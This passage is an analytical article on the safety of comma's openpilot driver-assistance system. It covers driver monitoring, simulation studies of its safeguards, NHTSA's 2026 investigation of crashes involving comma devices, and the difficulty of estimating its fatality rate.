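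Drivers also adapt to the alerts. Researchers observed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3 for a month. Over that time, the drivers responded to alerts faster, so fewer alerts escalated. They also learned the sequence of warnings and found the intervals in which they could do other things. A drop in serious alerts can therefore mean that drivers are paying more attention, or that they have learned how long they can look away. openpilot's alerts also escalate in fixed stages, so its users could learn the timing too.

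Among the Subaru owners who used monitoring, 64% agreed that it made them safer drivers, and 19% thought an alert had helped them avoid a crash. These are opinions, and Cox and colleagues did not measure attention. Only 1.7% of invited owners completed the survey, and most of them were over 60. Their answers still suggest that many drivers will put up with a monitoring camera.

A driver who is watching the road may still be slow to act. comma advertises openpilot for hands-free driving, so the driver's hands may be in their lap, and they can look at a stopped truck for a while before realising that the car won't brake. comma ran into this problem when it trained version 0.9.0. The network had learned to estimate readiness from whether drivers soon intervened, and it flagged relaxed drivers who had done nothing for a long time. comma treated those flags as mistakes because the drivers were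 looking at the road, and it trained the helper model to remove them.

comma may have been right about most of those drivers. But someone who has sat back for half an hour without touching the controls could also be slower to brake, and in that case the network had noticed something real. To find out, comma would need to measure how quickly drivers whom the monitoring rates as attentive respond when openpilot makes a mistake. It does not appear to have published such a measurement, although its logs already record the moment at which each driver takes over.

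## Outside experiments and the crash record

In simulation, researchers can set a driver's reaction time and measure its effect. For *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues connected openpilot 0.9.7 to MetaDrive, comma's official simulator. They ran six scenarios 20 times each, with a virtual car on openpilot traveling at 50 mph as it came up behind slower traffic.

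Without interference from the researchers, the car crashed in 12 of the 120 runs. Ten of the crashes came from one scenario, in which the vehicle ahead was traveling at 30 mph and suddenly braked to a stop. openpilot's collision warning went off, but the car was entering a curve too fast to stop in time. That scenario's 20 runs used only two starting distances, so the ten crashes may all have come from one of those distances rather than from a 50% chance of crashing on each run.

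openpilot also braked late when nothing went wrong. In one run behind a car at a steady 30 mph, it dropped from about 49 mph to 21 mph in under five seconds, well below the speed of the car it was following.

### Which safeguards prevented crashes

The researchers then corrupted openpilot's estimate of the distance to the car ahead, its estimate of the road's curve, or both. Without safeguards, every run ended in a crash. With safeguards, Chen and colleagues found that these shares of the crashes disappeared:

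| Safeguards | Wrong distance | Wrong curve | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and panda-style checks | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Emergency braking that uses openpilot's wrong data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, checks and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

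Automatic emergency braking prevented every crash caused by a wrong distance estimate when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on openpilot's corrupted estimate. comma says the factory emergency braking stays active in cars that run openpilot, but the researchers note that some cars may switch it off while driver assistance is running.

Crashes caused by errors in the curve estimate were harder to prevent because a car leaves its lane quickly. The driver's reaction time mattered most in these runs. A driver who reacted after one second prevented 78% of the crashes, and one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. The researchers also tried a neural network that took over when its commands differed too much from openpilot's. It prevented nearly all the forward collisions in the runs with distance errors, but in about two thirds of those runs the car left its lane or hit a vehicle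 beside it.

Combining safeguards sometimes prevented fewer crashes than relying on one alone. When both estimates were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69% of crashes, but the driver together with the checks and emergency braking prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the emergency braking, which had priority over the driver in their simulation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver and the checks without emergency braking prevented only 38%. The paper doesn't explain this drop. It may be an artefact of how the simulation combined the driver and the checks, because a real panda can't restrict the driver's own use of the pedals and steering.

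In the simulation, the researchers used their own checker in place of the panda. It followed the panda's logic and used the same caps on acceleration and braking, so the experiment tested the idea rather than comma's code. When openpilot misjudged the distance, the driver alone prevented 40% of crashes, and the driver and checker together prevented only 45%. A small effect is to be expected, because a car that overestimates the gap ahead mostly brakes too little or too late, which leaves the checker nothing to block.

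The simulation also favored openpilot because the simulated driver always watched the road, noticed every warning and responded after the same delay. The simulation did not include driver monitoring. On the other hand, comma trained its driving network on recordings of real roads, so the network may perform worse on computer-generated ones. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't predict how often real cars would crash.

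### The same start, two outcomes

In an older experiment, Weng, Zhu and Redmill (2022) used a different simulator, CARLA, to run openpilot ten times through each of 48 scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme. In each scenario, the car ahead was standing still, moving steadily or braking. They report in *A Formal Safety Characterization of Advanced Driver Assist Systems* that the same starting conditions could produce a safe stop in one run and a collision in another, which complicates any test of openpilot.

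A single successful test is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if ten runs out of ten are safe, the true crash rate in that scenario could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

openpilot hit a stationary car ahead almost every time at speeds of 4.5 metres per second (10 mph) and above. At 4.5 metres per second, a car braking at openpilot's cap stops in less than three metres, so the cap cannot explain most of the failures at the low end. openpilot must have recognised the obstacle too late or failed to act on it. Weng and colleagues note that comma did not design openpilot for emergency collision avoidance, and they do not describe any model of the panda's checks. comma has replaced the driving network several times since, so the result is mainly of historical interest, though federal investigators are now looking at the same situation.

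Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tested openpilot in a real car, was more impressed. In 2020 it rated the Comma Two, an earlier device that ran openpilot, highly among driver-assistance systems, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese trade article. That rating predates all three devices in the federal investigation, and a system can do well in everyday driving and still have rare, serious failures.

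### The federal investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, on 21 September 2026. At this stage, the agency gathers data and decides whether to look further. The evaluation covers openpilot and about 30,000 devices of three generations (the comma three, comma 3X and comma four). The agency wants to assess the system's performance and safeguards, according to Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths*.

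The case is based on five crashes. Two of them killed three people, and four injured 11 others, some seriously. Lambert reports that NHTSA's early review of the data found that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" stopped, slow or merging vehicles in its lane.

Three of the crashes show how varied the evidence is:

| Crash | What happened | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
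| Missouri, September 2025 | A 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead at about 82 mph, causing serious injury | The driver had reportedly fallen asleep |
| Louisiana, February 2026 | A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped police car, killing two people | The device reportedly ran a fork |
| Utah, July 2026 | A 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph | Which system controlled the speed is unclear |

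Lambert found four of the five crashes in NHTSA's public data. Only one of those four was fatal, the Louisiana crash, so the missing crash must be the other fatal one. If two people died in Louisiana, the missing crash killed one.

It is less certain than the headlines suggest that openpilot was driving in these crashes. NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was "on or engaged" in "multiple crashes". Carscoops writes that this was true of all five, which goes further than the agency's quoted words. Neither statement settles whether openpilot was driving, because a device can be on but not engaged, while the driver does all the steering and braking. In some cars, openpilot only steers, and the factory system controls the speed.

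According to 汽车商业评论, Honda's report on the Missouri crash draws on police and court documents, which say that the driver set the cruise control to 80 mph and then fell asleep. The car was doing about 82 mph when it crashed, so apparently neither the driver nor any system had slowed it much. Under comma's original 2018 timings, openpilot would have begun slowing the car after six seconds of inattention. It may not have done so because it was not engaged, the monitoring missed the driver's closed eyes, someone had altered the software, or the factory system controlled the speed. The published facts do not show which explanation is correct.

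comma had not answered a request for comment from the news site TechCrunch, and neither had Hotz, who stepped back from daily work at the company in 2022. This comes from IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report. comma's only known account of any of the crashes is the report it filed with NHTSA about Louisiana.

NHTSA may close the investigation without action or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. In early December 2026, the investigation was probably still a preliminary evaluation. NHTSA's list of its ten most recent investigations at that time, opened between 23 October and 19 November, did not include an upgrade of the comma case.

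### The Louisiana crash

Louisiana police described a February crash that appears to match the one in NHTSA's data. The RAV4 hit an empty, marked Gonzales police car that was stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two passengers in the back of the RAV4 died.

In its report, comma wrote that the device appeared to be running third-party software, not official openpilot. IT之家 identifies the software as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. NHTSA has said forks may have been involved in some of the crashes, including at least one of the fatal ones.

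comma's reply is relevant but does not settle who was responsible. A fork usually keeps much of comma's code. If FrogPilot's developers had changed how the car follows traffic and this caused the crash, the fault would be theirs. If the fork used comma's driving network unchanged and the network overlooked the police car, the official version might have done the same. Investigators need the exact version of the software, its settings and the log of the drive. comma's rules for forks cannot establish what was running in this car.

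If the fork was engaged and controlling the speed, it failed to brake enough for a stationary car. The driver did not brake or steer away in time, and any factory emergency braking did not prevent the impact. In that case, either the monitoring failed to get the driver's attention back, or the driver was looking at the road and still reacted too late. The panda may still have worked correctly, since none of its limits requires a car to brake.

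The same is true of the other crashes, as far as the published accounts show. If the cars simply failed to respond to traffic ahead, the crashes are directly relevant to comma's claim that doing nothing is always safe, but they are not evidence that the panda's limits are badly chosen or that its code has bugs.

### "Hands free"

NHTSA's summary of the case quotes comma's advertising: "hands free driving for the car you already have", a 15-minute installation, and software that "[c]an drive for hours without intervention". But comma also warns that the driver must stay alert and that the cruise control handles stationary vehicles poorly.

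The two messages do not strictly contradict each other. "Hands free" does not refer to the eyes, and comma also describes driving with openpilot as "hands-off, eyes-on". The claim about hours without intervention may be true of many drives. comma can fairly say it warned its customers about the kind of crash NHTSA is investigating.

But drivers learn from experience as well as from the manual, and after several hours in which openpilot has needed no help, they can easily forget the warning about stopped vehicles. The advertisement presents those hours as a reason to buy the product. 汽车商业评论 adds that the monitoring may create false confidence, because drivers may expect the device to raise an alarm whenever their attention slips. NHTSA made a similar objection to the comma one in 2016. A warning matters less to safety if the company can foresee that many drivers will stop acting on it.

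### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

comma is not alone in having this problem. Ford's BlueCruise also allows hands-free driving under the eye of a camera, and in early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, Texas, one ran into the back of a Honda CR-V on Interstate 10 and killed its occupant, as SiliconANGLE's *Ford probed in US after fatal collisions in self-driving cars* (2024) describes. The other crash, near Philadelphia, killed two people, according to Associated Press' *Authorities probe a second fatal Ford EV crash* (2024). Both happened at night on controlled-access highways, which drivers can enter and leave only by ramps (WardsAuto gives these details).

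The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order a recall, published its report on 31 March 2026. In a letter to the US transportation secretary, NTSB (2026) lists alcohol-impaired driving among the safety issues it found. The others concern partial automation and government oversight of it: the limitations of driver monitoring, the lack of federal rules on what data a car must record, and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes they must report.

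NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise found that the system could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. This helps explain why stopped vehicles are a persistent problem. At highway speed, a car must start braking while the obstacle is still far away, which is when the system is most likely to be wrong about it. A system that brakes for every suspected obstacle will sometimes stop for nothing in front of other traffic, but one that waits to be sure may not leave enough time to stop.

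Unlike comma, Ford builds the whole car and allows BlueCruise only on certain mapped highways, yet two fatal BlueCruise crashes still happened. The openpilot crashes alone therefore cannot show that an add-on device is worse than a factory system. But the comparison doesn't excuse comma, because its argument depends on its camera reliably keeping a driver ready for a stopped vehicle, and the BlueCruise crashes show that Ford's camera did not.

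### Three deaths in 414.6 million miles

comma counts 414.6 million miles driven by cars with its devices. Three deaths over that distance come to about 0.7 per 100 million miles, while the figure for all American driving in recent years is a little over one. It would be easy to conclude that openpilot is safer than ordinary driving, but the calculation cannot support that.

The distance includes miles that people drove themselves. An older comma web page put openpilot's share at 56%. If that still holds, openpilot has driven about 232 million miles, and the rate changes considerably depending on which deaths one counts:

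| Deaths counted | Per 100 million miles, all driving | Per 100 million miles, openpilot engaged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Only the death outside Louisiana, leaving out the reported fork | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All three plus one unreported death | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The first row is above the national figure in one column and below it in the other. Nobody outside the investigation can say which row is right, because the public does not know whether openpilot was engaged in the fatal crashes. Leaving out the fork is also fair only if all miles driven with forks are left out, and comma's total does not separate those miles.

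A death could realistically have gone unreported. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies only to companies that the agency has identified, and only to certain crashes. A company also has to learn of a crash before it can report it. Consumer Reports (2026) urged NHTSA to make sure that no serious incident goes unreported merely because of how a manufacturer accesses its vehicle data. Learning of crashes is particularly difficult for comma, because its users can turn off data collection or install a fork. NHTSA learned of the five crashes from company reports, but also from a consumer complaint and its own enquiries to police.

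Two fatal crashes are also too few to give a stable rate. If crashes happen independently, two in 414.6 million miles are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 0.06 to 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That range doesn't account for any missing reports. In addition, comma's miles have built up over years, whereas the three crashes in the table of cases all happened within eleven months. A long-run average would hide any recent change in risk, such as one caused by new software or a different kind of customer.

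Even an exact rate for openpilot would not be fairly comparable to the national figure, which includes old cars without emergency braking, motorcycles, pedestrians and drivers on unlit country roads. openpilot works only in fairly modern cars, and its users probably engage it most on highways, where deaths per mile are lower. They also tend to take over when driving becomes difficult, so openpilot's total excludes some of the most dangerous miles. A useful comparison would match similar cars and drivers on the same kinds of road, with and without openpilot engaged. comma's logs could supply much of the mileage data, but counting the crashes would require a way to find those that comma never hears about.
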